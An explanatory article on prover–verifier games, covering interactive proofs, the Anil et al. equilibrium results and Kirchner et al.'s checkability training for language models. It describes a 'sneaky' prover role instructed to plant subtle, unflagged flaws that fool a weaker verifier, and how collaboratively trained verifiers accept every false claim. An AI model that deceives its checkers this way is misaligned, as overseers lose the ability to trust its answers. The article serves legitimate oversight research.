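# Prover–verifier games: training AI systems to give answers that weaker judges can check

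## What is a prover–verifier game, and what is it for?

A prover–verifier game is a method of training AI systems in which a stronger model, the prover, argues for an answer and a weaker model, the verifier, decides whether to accept it. The verifier is rewarded for judging correctly and the prover for persuading it, so the prover's claims can't be taken on trust. Researchers design the rules so that, if training goes well, the prover can persuade the verifier reliably only by giving a correct answer with reasoning the verifier can check. The idea comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, and researchers have applied it to large language models since 2024.

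A prover–verifier game is meant for situations in which a model's answer may be right but nobody weaker than the model can tell. Mathematicians faced this in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. "The paper is not written for humans," the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano said of the 166-page proof (NPR, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Still, few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong, because OpenAI had also published a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof, and the Lean code compiled.

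A few weeks later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two versions did not match. In one lemma, the written proof controls a function with four extra derivatives where the Lean proof needs five, and elsewhere the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. The paper also shows the danger with a school-level example. A user gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, which rested on the false factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the right factors, but the written proof was still wrong.

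Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Even then, a computer has checked one proof and people still have to check the other. Often there is no Lean version. Around 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), and three of the papers without it have since been retracted because of a sign error.

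Outside mathematics, answers are usually harder to check. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the example of a powerful AI system that writes code for tasks people have described in ordinary language, leaving some requirements unstated because everybody is supposed to know them. The code may well be right, but it is inscrutable. A weaker system that people do trust has to decide whether the code does what they asked for, even though it could not have written the code itself. Hammond and Adam-Day assume that nobody can practically turn such a task description into a specification for formal verification, so tools such as Lean can't help. The remaining option is to make the stronger system argue that its code is correct in a form that the weaker one can test.

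### Interactive proofs

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) defined this kind of exchange mathematically in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. Their prover has unlimited computing power and need not be trusted. Their verifier is honest but limited to polynomial time, meaning its running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They compared an ordinary proof to one in a book, whose writer must answer every possible question in advance, and an interactive proof to one explained in class, where listeners can ask questions. In both cases, it doesn't matter how long the prover takes to find the proof, as long as the verifier's part is easy.

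Take the claim that 8,051 is composite, that is, the product of two smaller whole numbers. Somebody without a trick would divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, and would succeed only at the twenty-third, 83. The prover does this work and sends two numbers, 83 and 97. The verifier does one multiplication, gets 8,051 and accepts. Now take the same claim about 8,053, which is prime. However clever the prover is, it has nothing to send, because no two smaller whole numbers multiply to 8,053. Finding the factor is the hard part and checking it is easy, and the gap grows quickly with the size of the number. (Computers can in fact test whether a number is prime without finding factors, so a real verifier could manage this particular claim alone. The example shows the shape of a proof.)

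The exchange is trustworthy because it has completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept every correct claim. Soundness means that no prover, honest or not, can get it to accept an incorrect one. Both are needed, because a verifier could trivially be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything. Soundness also depends on the verifier's rule, not only on arithmetic. A verifier that compared only the last digit would accept 7 × 1,149 as a factorisation of 8,053, although the product is 8,043.

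The two properties cover only proofs that a claim is true. In the journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) point out that when a claim is false, the prover doesn't have to convince the verifier that it is false. A verifier that receives no factors of 8,053 has not learned that 8,053 is prime, because the prover may just not have been good enough to find any.

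Goldwasser and colleagues also allowed a small chance of error, because their verifier may make random choices. Hammond and Adam-Day state the condition with two error rates, c and s. If the claim is true, the verifier accepts the honest prover's case with probability at least 1 − c. If the claim is false, it rejects with probability at least 1 − s, whichever prover it faces. The two rates must add up to less than 1. This requirement excludes a verifier that ignores the prover and accepts at random with probability p, since c would then be 1 − p and s would be p, which add up to exactly 1. In the factoring example, both rates are zero.

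An example from Goldwasser and colleagues shows how coin tosses help the verifier. The prover claims that a number y is not a square modulo m, meaning that no whole number, when squared and divided by m, leaves the same remainder as y. Nobody knows a quick way to decide this without the factors of m. The verifier picks a random number, squares it, and tosses a coin. On heads it leaves the square alone, and on tails it multiplies the square by y. It then divides the result by m, sends the prover the remainder, and asks how the coin fell. If the claim is true, the multiplied numbers are never squares modulo m, so a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If the claim is false, the two kinds of number look exactly alike and the prover can only guess. Over twenty rounds, it would guess every toss correctly with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The verifier can therefore become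 nearly certain of a claim that it could not check by itself, while trusting only its own coin.

### When both parties are neural networks

In these examples, a mathematician designed the proof format and proved that it works. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked whether two neural networks could learn a format through training. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover always argued for "yes", so it was a helper when "yes" was correct and an adversary otherwise. After training, the prover sent the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier accepted them. When the image had no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected them. The coordinates serve the same purpose as 83 and 97, but the researchers hadn't specified that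 format.

This kind of learning needs labels. We can check whether 83 × 97 is 8,051 by multiplying, but an untrained network has no rule for checking answers and must start from questions whose right answers, called the ground truth, are already known. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used grade-school mathematics problems and a program that compared each solution's final answer with the known one. A solution therefore counts as "correct" in their work if it reaches the right number, even through a bad step. The verifier's input is the problem and the proposed solution, without the known answer, and the labels are used only to train it.

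The guarantees also become approximate. Kirchner and colleagues regard perfect completeness and soundness as impractical for neural networks. For completeness, they want the prover to solve most problems when its role is to help, and the verifier to accept most of those correct solutions. In place of perfect soundness, they want the verifier to accept few wrong solutions from provers that try to fool it. Goldwasser and colleagues required protection against every prover, but Kirchner and colleagues require it only against provers of the same model family as the helpful one. They argue that a user needs to be safe from the kind of model he or she is actually asking. Their experiments test only a limited set of attacks that stay fairly close to an honest solution, so an attack that nobody tried could still succeed.

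How serious that is depends on whether one measures the verifier's average error or its worst-case error. A verifier that is always wrong on one input in a thousand and always right on the others has an average error of 0.1% and a worst-case error of 100%. Machine learning normally minimises average error, but Hammond and Adam-Day argue that for safety-critical systems one would rather minimise worst-case error. In their programming example, a verifier with a low average error judges most of the code it sees correctly, but the prover may know of some bad code that the verifier would accept. A low average error is therefore not very reassuring if the prover can choose what to submit.

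Researchers also disagree about how to define completeness. Kirchner and colleagues require the helpful prover to be right, and the verifier to accept, on every problem. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, find this unnatural, because a model can get some problems wrong and still give checkable proofs on the others. Their definition applies only where the prover's answer is right. A prover that solves 60 problems out of 100, with a verifier that accepts all 60 correct solutions and none of the wrong ones, fails the first definition but can pass the second. The second seems closer to the 1985 idea, in which the honest prover has nothing to prove when a claim is false, and it separates whether the prover's answers can be checked from how good the prover is.

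### Legible, checkable, explainable

Legibility is how easily a human or a weaker model can tell from a solution's text whether the solution is correct. Kirchner and colleagues measured legibility to humans by how accurately people judged solutions under time pressure, and they note that this is one measure among many. Checkability means that a particular prover and verifier together satisfy completeness and soundness, exactly or approximately. Because it depends on both, a proof that one verifier can check may be useless to another.

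OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is an extreme case. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the Lean code runs to around a million lines, which a computer can check. The proof in ordinary language takes 1,147 pages, and the five physicists who reviewed the claim wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. Their review, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), says the hard question was whether the theorem in the code was the one that OpenAI had announced. The first formal statement was a bit too weak, so the reviewers wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. Checking the code by machine does not settle a remaining dispute about the announcement. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*,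 a blog post, still calls it misleading because the official text of the prize problem excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless further results come with it.

Explainability is different again, because an explanation here is an account of how the model reached its answer, whether right or wrong. Multiplying 83 by 97 proves that 8,051 is composite but doesn't show how the prover found those factors. It may have tried every prime in turn, or noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Conversely, a complete record of how a model went wrong would explain its answer without making it correct.

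Kirchner and colleagues call legibility and explainability complementary, and hold that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high. That is plausible for a bridge or a drug dose, but less obviously right for mathematics. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told NPR of the Navier–Stokes problem that "it was about the human understanding behind it". A legible proof also does little to address concerns about a model's goals, because it supports the result but is almost no evidence of why the model produced it.

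### How the players learn, and where the game can settle

With language models, the proof is usually a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before or with its answer. The verifier reads this text and estimates the probability that the answer is correct, giving a score between 0 and 1. Kirchner and colleagues call this score convincingness. During training, an algorithm compares the verifier's scores with the ground truth and adjusts its network to reduce the errors.

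The prover is trained by reinforcement learning. It writes a solution and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes solutions with high rewards more likely. Reinforcement learning is necessary because text consists of separate word choices, so calculus cannot be used to find how a slight change in the text would change the verifier's score. In Kirchner and colleagues' version, the reward depends on whether the solution is correct and how convincing it is. The prover plays two roles: the helpful role is rewarded for convincing correct solutions, and the sneaky role for convincing incorrect ones.

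Each player's best strategy depends on the other's, so researchers use two ideas from game theory to describe where training might settle. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Such an equilibrium can be a bad outcome. Suppose the prover sends random numbers and the verifier ignores them and guesses. The verifier gains nothing by using random numbers, and the prover gains nothing by sending real factors to a verifier that ignores them, so neither has a reason to change strategy.

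In a leader–follower (or Stackelberg) equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first, taking into account that the other will then respond as well as it can. A verifier considering the last-digit rule can predict that a prover will answer with something like 7 × 1,149, so it does better to commit to the full multiplication. Let a be the leader's strategy, b the follower's, and L(a, b) the leader's loss. At a Nash equilibrium, a minimises L(a, b) with b fixed, whereas at a leader–follower equilibrium, a minimises L(a, b(a)), where b(a) is the follower's best reply to a. Anil and colleagues proved that the choice of leader matters a great deal and that the verifier should lead.

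Anil and colleagues introduced prover–verifier games in 2021 and tried them on two small algorithmic tasks. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with them and had people judge the solutions. The same year, Hammond and Adam-Day at Oxford extended the theory to several rounds and several provers. In 2026, Kim and Lee at KAIST divided the prover's work between a solver that finds the answer and a translator that rewrites the solution in checkable form.

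## Which rules make an honest proof the best strategy?

Anil and colleagues gave the prover no reward for honesty. In their game, the verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover tries to make it answer "yes" whatever the truth is. Sending a real proof is still the prover's best strategy under some rules but not others. To find out which, the researchers fixed the penalties for each player's mistakes and varied the order of play.

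### Allies on true claims, opponents on false ones

In each round, the prover sees a question x and sends a message z. The verifier sees the question and the message and gives each possible answer a probability. Write y for the right answer, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and p(y | x, z) for the probability that the verifier gives to y. Training tries to make each player's loss as small as possible, and the two losses are:

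verifier's loss = average of −log p(y | x, z)

prover's loss = average of −log p(1 | x, z)

The averages are over the questions and the prover's messages. The formulas differ only in that the verifier's loss contains the right answer where the prover's contains "yes". −log p is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. The logarithm also gives each player a training signal until the verifier assigns probability 1 to the answer in that player's loss.

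Suppose the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. If "yes" is right, both players have a loss of −log 0.9, or about 0.11 (with natural logarithms), and any message that raises the probability of "yes" lowers both losses. If "no" is right, the prover's loss is still 0.11, but the verifier's is −log 0.1, or about 2.30, and any message that lowers one player's loss raises the other's. For example, if the question is whether 8,051 is composite, the prover can lower both losses by sending the factors 83 and 97. If the question is about 8,053, which is prime, the prover lowers its own loss by getting the verifier to accept a pair of factors that doesn't work.

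The two situations correspond to completeness and soundness, which Anil and colleagues restate in terms that machine-learning researchers use to score classifiers. Recall is the share of true claims that the verifier accepts, and precision is the share of accepted claims that are true. In their version, completeness requires perfect recall with at least one prover. Soundness requires perfect precision with every prover, so one prover that gets a false claim accepted is enough to show that the verifier's rule isn't sound.

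The theorems assume that at least one of the rules the verifier could adopt is complete and sound, and they address whether the players will find such a rule. For example, a verifier that can multiply may learn to check factors by multiplying them. If it can't multiply, and nothing else it can do would work as a check, no scoring system will help.

### Eight orders of play

A player's strategy is its whole way of behaving. For a neural network, it is the set of weights that determines how the network responds to every possible input. The order of play is the order in which the players commit to their strategies. It also matters when they learn the problem, meaning the question together with its right answer. If the players commit at the same time, the problem can be revealed before or after, which gives two versions of the game. If one commits first, either player can lead, and the problem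 can be revealed before, between or after the two commitments, which gives six more.

For each version of the game, Anil and colleagues asked whether every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium. If not, training could reach a good protocol and then move away from it. They also asked whether every equilibrium is a complete and sound protocol. If not, training could settle on a useless protocol.

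| Order | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both players together, problem | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Problem, both players together | No | No | Trivial verifier |
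| Problem, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

Only the first three orders admit proper proof protocols as equilibria, and only the first two admit nothing else.

Four of the eight versions fail because the verifier knows the problem before it picks a rule, so it can pick a trivial one. If the problem is whether 8,051 is composite, the rule "always answer yes" gives the verifier a loss of zero. For 8,053, which is prime, "always answer no" does equally well. Neither rule checks anything, and either would be useless on the next number. A verifier too weak to factor numbers can still pick the right constant answer, because the limits on its abilities apply to the rule it adopts and not to how it chooses that rule. A constant answer is a very simple rule, and the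 verifier chooses it by minimising a loss that already contains the right answer. A network that memorised the answers to a handful of training questions would fail in much the same way.

When the prover commits to a strategy first and the problem is revealed last, the prover does best by telling the verifier nothing. Suppose the number is equally likely to be 8,051, which is composite, or 8,053, which is prime, and the verifier can tell them apart only by multiplying factors it is sent. The prover wants the verifier to answer "yes, it is composite" in both cases, and its loss is the negative log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes". If the prover commits to sending real factors whenever they exist, the verifier's best reply is to accept when the factors multiply correctly and reject otherwise. The prover's loss is then zero on 8,051 but infinite on 8,053, so its average loss is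 infinite. If the prover instead commits to always sending a blank message, the verifier can do no better than give "yes" a probability of one half, and the prover's loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, on both numbers.

The reason applies beyond this extreme example. A verifier that moves second can work out what share of the questions behind each message have the answer "yes", and it should give that share as its probability. Averaged over all messages, these probabilities equal the overall share of true claims, which is one half in the example. The prover can't raise that average. It can only spread the probabilities out, which increases its average loss because the penalty is logarithmic. If half of the messages earned a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the prover's average loss would be about 1.20, compared with 0.69 for saying nothing. With a linear penalty, the two would give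 the same average loss, so the prover would still have no reason to send a proof. Anil and colleagues took the name from a media strategy of putting out so much material that people can't tell what is true.

If the prover and verifier commit to their strategies at the same time, before seeing the problem, every good protocol is an equilibrium. But so are some bad ones, such as one in which the prover sends random numbers and the verifier ignores them. This is a coordination problem because neither player gains by switching strategies alone, even though both would do better on true claims if they switched together.

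### Why the verifier should commit first

The coordination problem disappears if the verifier commits to its strategy first. It can commit to checking the factors it receives by multiplying them, which gives the prover a reason to send real factors whenever it can.

The first half of the theorem for verifier-first games is that any complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium. Under such a protocol, the verifier answers every question correctly, so its loss is zero and no other rule could lower it. The prover already gets the verifier to say "yes" on true claims, and soundness guarantees that no message would get a "yes" on false ones. Neither player therefore has a reason to change.

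Now suppose the verifier uses an incomplete or unsound rule, either alone or as part of a mixture. If the rule is incomplete, there is a true claim that no prover can get fully accepted. If it is unsound, there is a false claim that some prover can get accepted at least some of the time, and a prover giving its best reply will exploit this. In both cases, the verifier's loss is above zero. By assumption, the verifier could have committed to a complete and sound rule. The prover would then have replied with correct proofs, and the verifier's loss would have been zero. So the faulty rule wasn't the verifier's best choice and can't be part of an equilibrium.

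The second half fails under simultaneous play because it relies on the prover changing its messages in response to the verifier's new rule. In a Nash equilibrium, the verifier compares rules while the prover's messages stay fixed. If those messages are random numbers, a rule that multiplies them is no better than one that ignores them. The first half still holds, since it shows only that neither player gains by leaving a good protocol. Every verifier-first equilibrium is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, so researchers can look for a Nash equilibrium, which is easier to compute, and then test whether it is a good protocol.

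The theorem holds whether the prover commits before or after it sees the problem, provided that the verifier has already committed. A prover that commits afterwards can tailor its message to the problem instead of using one strategy for all problems, but a complete and sound rule works against either kind of prover.

The argument is short because it assumes that the verifier has a perfect rule available and that the prover always finds the best reply, even when that reply is an obscure false claim the verifier would accept. Kirchner and colleagues later proved a similar verifier-first theorem for their version of the game, with looser conditions on the losses and rewards. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that the equivalence in the one-message game can fail if the verifier may accept some false claims by chance.

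### The binary erasure channel, step by step

A theorem about equilibria doesn't show that training will reach one. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. When two players do this against each other, they can get stuck or go round in circles. To study this exactly, Anil and colleagues used a game small enough to solve by hand. They named it after the binary erasure channel of communication theory, a line that either delivers a bit (a 0 or a 1) intact or loses it.

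The question is a single bit x, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The right answer is "yes" if x is 1 and "no" if x is 0. The prover sees x and sends a message, and the verifier sees only the message. The permitted messages are:

- 1, which the prover may send only when x is 1
- 0, which the prover may send only when x is 0
- 2, 3 and so on up to K, which it may send in either case.

Message 1 is therefore an unforgeable proof that x is 1, and message 0 reveals that x is 0. The other messages carry no information of their own, so we can treat them as a single message, 2. In the equilibrium the researchers want, the prover sends 1 whenever x is 1, and the verifier answers "yes" to message 1 and "no" to any other message.

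Let a be the probability that the prover sends the proof when x is 1, and b the probability that it confesses when x is 0. The rest of the time, it sends message 2. Let q₀, q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of "yes" that the verifier gives after each message. The researchers also added a little smoothing to the verifier's loss, with a strength λ, which stops these probabilities from reaching exactly 0 or 1. Without it, a perfect verifier would give the prover an infinite loss on every false claim. The prover's average loss would then be infinite whatever it did on the true ones, and it would have no incentive to send proofs. With smoothing, the verifier's best replies are:

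q₁ = (1 + λ) / (1 + 2λ)

q₀ = λ / (1 + 2λ)

q₂ = (1 − a + λ(2 − a − b)) / ((2 − a − b)(1 + 2λ))

If λ = 0.05 and a and b both start at one third, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of about 0.95 after the proof, 0.05 after the confession and 0.50 after message 2, which true and false claims produce equally often.

**When play is simultaneous**, the prover treats these three numbers as fixed and adjusts its messages to them. If x is 1, the prover earns 0.95 with the proof and only 0.50 with message 2, so it sends the proof more often and a rises. If x is 0, it earns 0.50 with message 2 and 0.05 with the confession, so it confesses less often and b falls. Message 2 then comes mostly from false claims, so the verifier lowers q₂. When a has reached 0.8 and b has dropped to 0.1, for instance, q₂ is about 0.21. The proof is now even more attractive by comparison, so a keeps rising until it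 reaches 1. Every true claim then comes with a proof, and message 2 earns the prover the same 0.05 as a confession.

Anil and colleagues proved that gradient descent always ends this way if the prover starts with some chance of sending each permitted message and the learning rates are reasonable. The game also has a bad equilibrium, in which the prover always sends 2 and the verifier gives "yes" a probability of one half regardless of the message. Training avoids it because the prover sends a few proofs from the beginning, perhaps by accident, and the verifier learns from these that it can trust message 1.

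**When the prover leads**, it also takes into account how the verifier will react, and this reverses the result. Suppose a and b again start at one third. Sending the proof slightly more often lowers the prover's loss at a rate of about 0.65, because the proof is more convincing than message 2. But it also makes the verifier more suspicious of message 2, which raises the loss at a rate of about 0.91. So the prover sends the proof less often. It also confesses less often, until a and b both fall to zero and it sends message 2 whatever x is. The verifier can then only guess. With λ = 0.05, the prover's average loss is 0.69, compared with about 1.57 at the honest equilibrium.

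In both proofs, the verifier settles on its best reply to the prover's current messages. The proofs differ in whether the prover's updates account for that reply in advance. "Going first" therefore depends on how the training algorithm computes each player's updates and has little to do with which network runs first. A designer could accidentally create the flood-the-zone problem by giving the prover a learning rule that accounts for how the verifier will adapt. For the verifier-first game, the researchers showed only local convergence, meaning that training reaches the equilibrium if it starts close enough.

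The rules of the erasure channel prevent the prover from forging a proof, which makes one part of the problem very easy. In a realistic task, a prover can send a message that only looks like a proof, and the verifier has to learn which messages are hard to fake.

### Freezing the verifier

The researchers then trained neural networks on two tasks with ordinary gradient methods, updating the players in turn. Calculating how the prover would respond to every change in the verifier takes a lot of computation, so they looked for Nash equilibria and tested afterwards whether the verifier's rule was robust.

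The verifier's accuracy during training is a poor test of whether it has learned to check proofs, because it may be relying on an accidental habit of the prover. Suppose that the prover's messages happened to contain slightly larger numbers when the claim was false. The verifier could learn to answer correctly every time from the size of the numbers alone, but it would fail against a prover without this habit.

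Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and gave its opponent extra resources in two tests. In the first, they trained the prover for another 500 steps against the frozen verifier. In the second, they used a more powerful optimisation method to directly adjust the prover's message for each question, making the verifier as likely as possible to accept. These tests match the two verifier-first orders of play, because the opponent responds to a verifier whose strategy is already fixed, with a general strategy in the first test and question by question in the second.

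For comparison, they trained other verifiers with a fully collaborative prover, whose objective was always to get the verifier to answer correctly. They then froze these verifiers and attacked them in the same way.

The first task was the erasure channel, now with 16 possible messages and small networks in place of the formulas. The verifier quickly learned to associate message 0 with the answer "no", and it learned the full protocol at around the 400th iteration.

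The second task was to decide whether a plus sign was blue or red. Each image was 10 by 10 pixels, in two colours, and contained one plus three pixels wide and high. (The paper's text and illustration disagree about which colour counts as "yes", but the task is symmetrical, so the disagreement doesn't matter.) The prover saw the whole image and sent a list of 32 numbers. These numbers determined the positions of four movable windows, through which the verifier saw only parts of the image. The verifier could disregard what it saw there. The prover's message could help the verifier because it couldn't look everywhere, and the verifier could check whether there was a blue plus where the prover had directed it.

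In both tasks, the game-trained verifiers had a recall of 1.0 under both attacks, so they still accepted every true claim. The published tables appear to contain a labelling error, because they give the collaboratively trained verifiers a recall of 1.0 and a "precision" of 0.0. A verifier with a recall of 1.0 accepts every true claim, so its precision must be above zero. If it accepted everything in a test set that was half true and half false, its precision would be 0.5.

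The captions of the same tables use another word for these scores, specificity, which is the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. A verifier that accepts everything has a recall of 1.0 and a specificity of 0.0, which fits the numbers. Read in this way, the results are:

| Task and attack | Specificity after game training | Specificity after collaborative training |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel, further trained prover | 1.0 | 0.0 |
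| Erasure channel, optimised messages | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Coloured plus, further trained prover | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Coloured plus, optimised messages | 0.99 | 0.0 |

Reading the measure as precision or as specificity makes little difference for the game-trained verifiers. A verifier that accepts no false claims scores 1.0 on both. With balanced questions and perfect recall, a specificity of 0.99 gives a precision of about 0.99.

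Under attack, the collaborative verifiers accepted every false claim. When the prover always helps, training does not reward the verifier for checking anything. The two networks can learn a code in which one kind of message means "yes" and another means "no". The code works while the prover is honest, but a deceptive prover can get a false claim accepted just by sending the message that means "yes". Work on interpretable classifiers, in which one network selects parts of an input for another to classify, has met a similar problem. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) describes how such networks can cheat when they cooperate, and how an adversarial selector can prevent it.

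I'd put more weight on this contrast than on the perfect scores.

The researchers stopped training on the erasure channel once the frozen verifier's scores reached 1, so a perfect result there shows only that training got that far. On the coloured plus, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. The published figures come from the checkpoint that did best against optimised messages, in the best of four runs with different random starting points. They show that a robust protocol can emerge, but not how often it does. Anil and colleagues also acknowledge that the verifier may accept some false proofs that are hard to find.

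Two training measures also helped avoid the coordination problem. The researchers found that making several verifier updates for each prover update helped stop the verifier from ignoring the messages early on, and they used five on the erasure channel. On the coloured plus, one was enough, but they first trained the prover by itself to recognise the colour, until it was right about 80% of the time, so that its first messages were likely to contain something useful. Training the prover for longer before the game made the results worse. According to the researchers, these measures made learning faster and more consistent but weren't essential.

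### Limits of the 2021 results

Both are toy tasks. It is obvious in advance what a good proof would be (the unforgeable message or the position of the plus), and the researchers had to weaken the verifier artificially so that it would need a prover. They argue that harder problems wouldn't require weakening the verifier. In the subset-sum problem, for example, the task is to find numbers in a list that add up to a given total. A small network may be unable to search all the combinations, but it can add up the numbers a prover picks out. This argument is plausible, but they didn't test it, and they left problems with no known method of checking to future work.

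The prover also sends only one message, and the verifier can't reply. This makes the game resemble the proofs that define NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Factoring 8,051 works this way, but the coin-tossing proof about squares doesn't, because its verifier has to send the prover a challenge and wait for an answer.

The theorems also describe exact equilibria, and training a large network will at best come close to one. A verifier near equilibrium might accept very few false claims, or it might accept a whole class of them that the prover hasn't found yet, and the theorems don't distinguish between these cases. Anil and colleagues warn that a system deployed before it reaches equilibrium could behave unexpectedly. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* argues that modern models are too complex for anyone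 to guarantee how they will generalise from a realistic number of training examples, and proposes measuring completeness and soundness directly on test data instead. This can be done for any trained prover and verifier, but it covers only the questions in the test set and the attacks that somebody tried.

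## How is a language model trained to give checkable solutions?

In the 2021 experiments, the verifier only had to look for a plus sign in a small picture. A verifier that judges written solutions has to be a language model itself. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had already trained such verifiers in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). One language model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, another estimated how likely each was to be correct, and the researchers kept the solution with the highest estimate. This improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. But accuracy peaked at around 400 solutions per problem and fell with more. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that more solutions are more likely to include a wrong one that fools the verifier, even though nobody had trained the first model to fool it.

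Kirchner and colleagues used a procedure called checkability training, which alternates between improving a small verifier and improving a large prover that has to convince it. They also trained a model to fool the verifier, so that the verifier could learn from those attempts. When they tried the simpler approach of rewarding a prover only for right answers, it ended up writing largely unintelligible solutions.

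### The players and the problems

Both models came from the GPT-4 family. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), pretraining the prover took about a thousand times as much computation as pretraining the verifier. Both models were also lightly trained on mathematical text, including human-written derivations. The models are now long out of date, but researchers were still building on the procedure in 2026.

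The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues had hired people to write. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A problem that OpenAI used as an illustration is of this kind: Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya. If Aliya is 3, how old is the father? (He is 45.)

GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems. To avoid running short of data while studying how the game unfolds, Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 problems that ChatGPT had generated. Their method resembles that of *TinyGSM* (2023), a collection of similar problems and Python solutions written by GPT-3.5. Some of the added answers may be wrong, but in a preliminary comparison, verifiers trained on synthetic problems did about as well on the test as verifiers trained on real ones.

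They then randomly split the training problems in half, with one half for the prover and the other for the verifier. If both had trained on the same problems, the verifier might have memorized some of the answers and scored the prover's solutions without checking the reasoning.

A single model plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover, and only the instructions differ. In both roles, the prover has to explain every step and finish with a numerical answer on its own line. In the sneaky role, it also receives a paragraph about a "dishonest mode", in which it has to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid for the user. It must not point out the flaw, and it is warned that it will get negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

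### One round of training

Each round has three steps:

1. The researchers take a fresh copy of the verifier and train it on solutions to its half of the problems, with labels showing which final answers are right.
2. They freeze the verifier, take a fresh copy of the prover, and train it by reinforcement learning on the other half. The prover plays each role about half the time.
3. The new prover writes solutions to the verifier's problems, and these join the training material for the next verifier.

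In the first round, round 0, the verifier trains only on solutions from the untrained prover, whose mistakes are accidental. Later verifiers train on a mix of solutions from the untrained prover and the provers of all previous rounds. Each of these provers contributes equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The number of solutions per problem stays the same, so new solutions replace some of the old ones.

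No weights carry over from one round to the next, so only this mixture preserves information from earlier rounds. If solutions using a trick that fooled the verifier in round 1 were dropped from the mixture, the round 4 verifier would not be trained on them and might be fooled by the same trick.

Training only roughly follows the verifier-first order that the theory recommends. The prover responds to a verifier whose rule is already fixed. A true leader would anticipate that response, but the verifier learns from what earlier provers wrote, and the next prover can write something different.

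### Theorem 1 and the missing weak verifier

Kirchner and colleagues state their versions of completeness and soundness in symbols. Let x be a problem and z a proposed solution, and let correct(x, z) be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier's score v(x, z) lies between 0 and 1. Write h for the helpful prover, s for the sneaky prover, and H for the family of models to which they belong. The two conditions are:

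- Completeness: for every x, correct(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover p in H and every x, if correct(x, p(x)) = 0, then v(x, p(x)) = 0.

In the matching game, half of the solutions come from each role. The verifier's loss on a solution is l(v, c), where c is the correct label. The loss is zero when the score equals the label and positive otherwise. The prover's reward is r(v, q), where q is 1 if the solution fits the role (right for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one) and 0 if it doesn't. The reward can take many forms, provided that:

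- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂, so that a solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂, so that among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

Theorem 1 assumes that H contains every deterministic function from problems to solutions. Under this assumption, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they form a verifier-leading equilibrium with some sneaky prover.

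One half of the proof is similar to the 2021 proof. With a complete and sound pair, the helpful prover already earns the highest possible reward, r(1, 1), the sneaky prover can't earn more than r(0, 1), and the verifier's loss is zero, so none of the three can do better.

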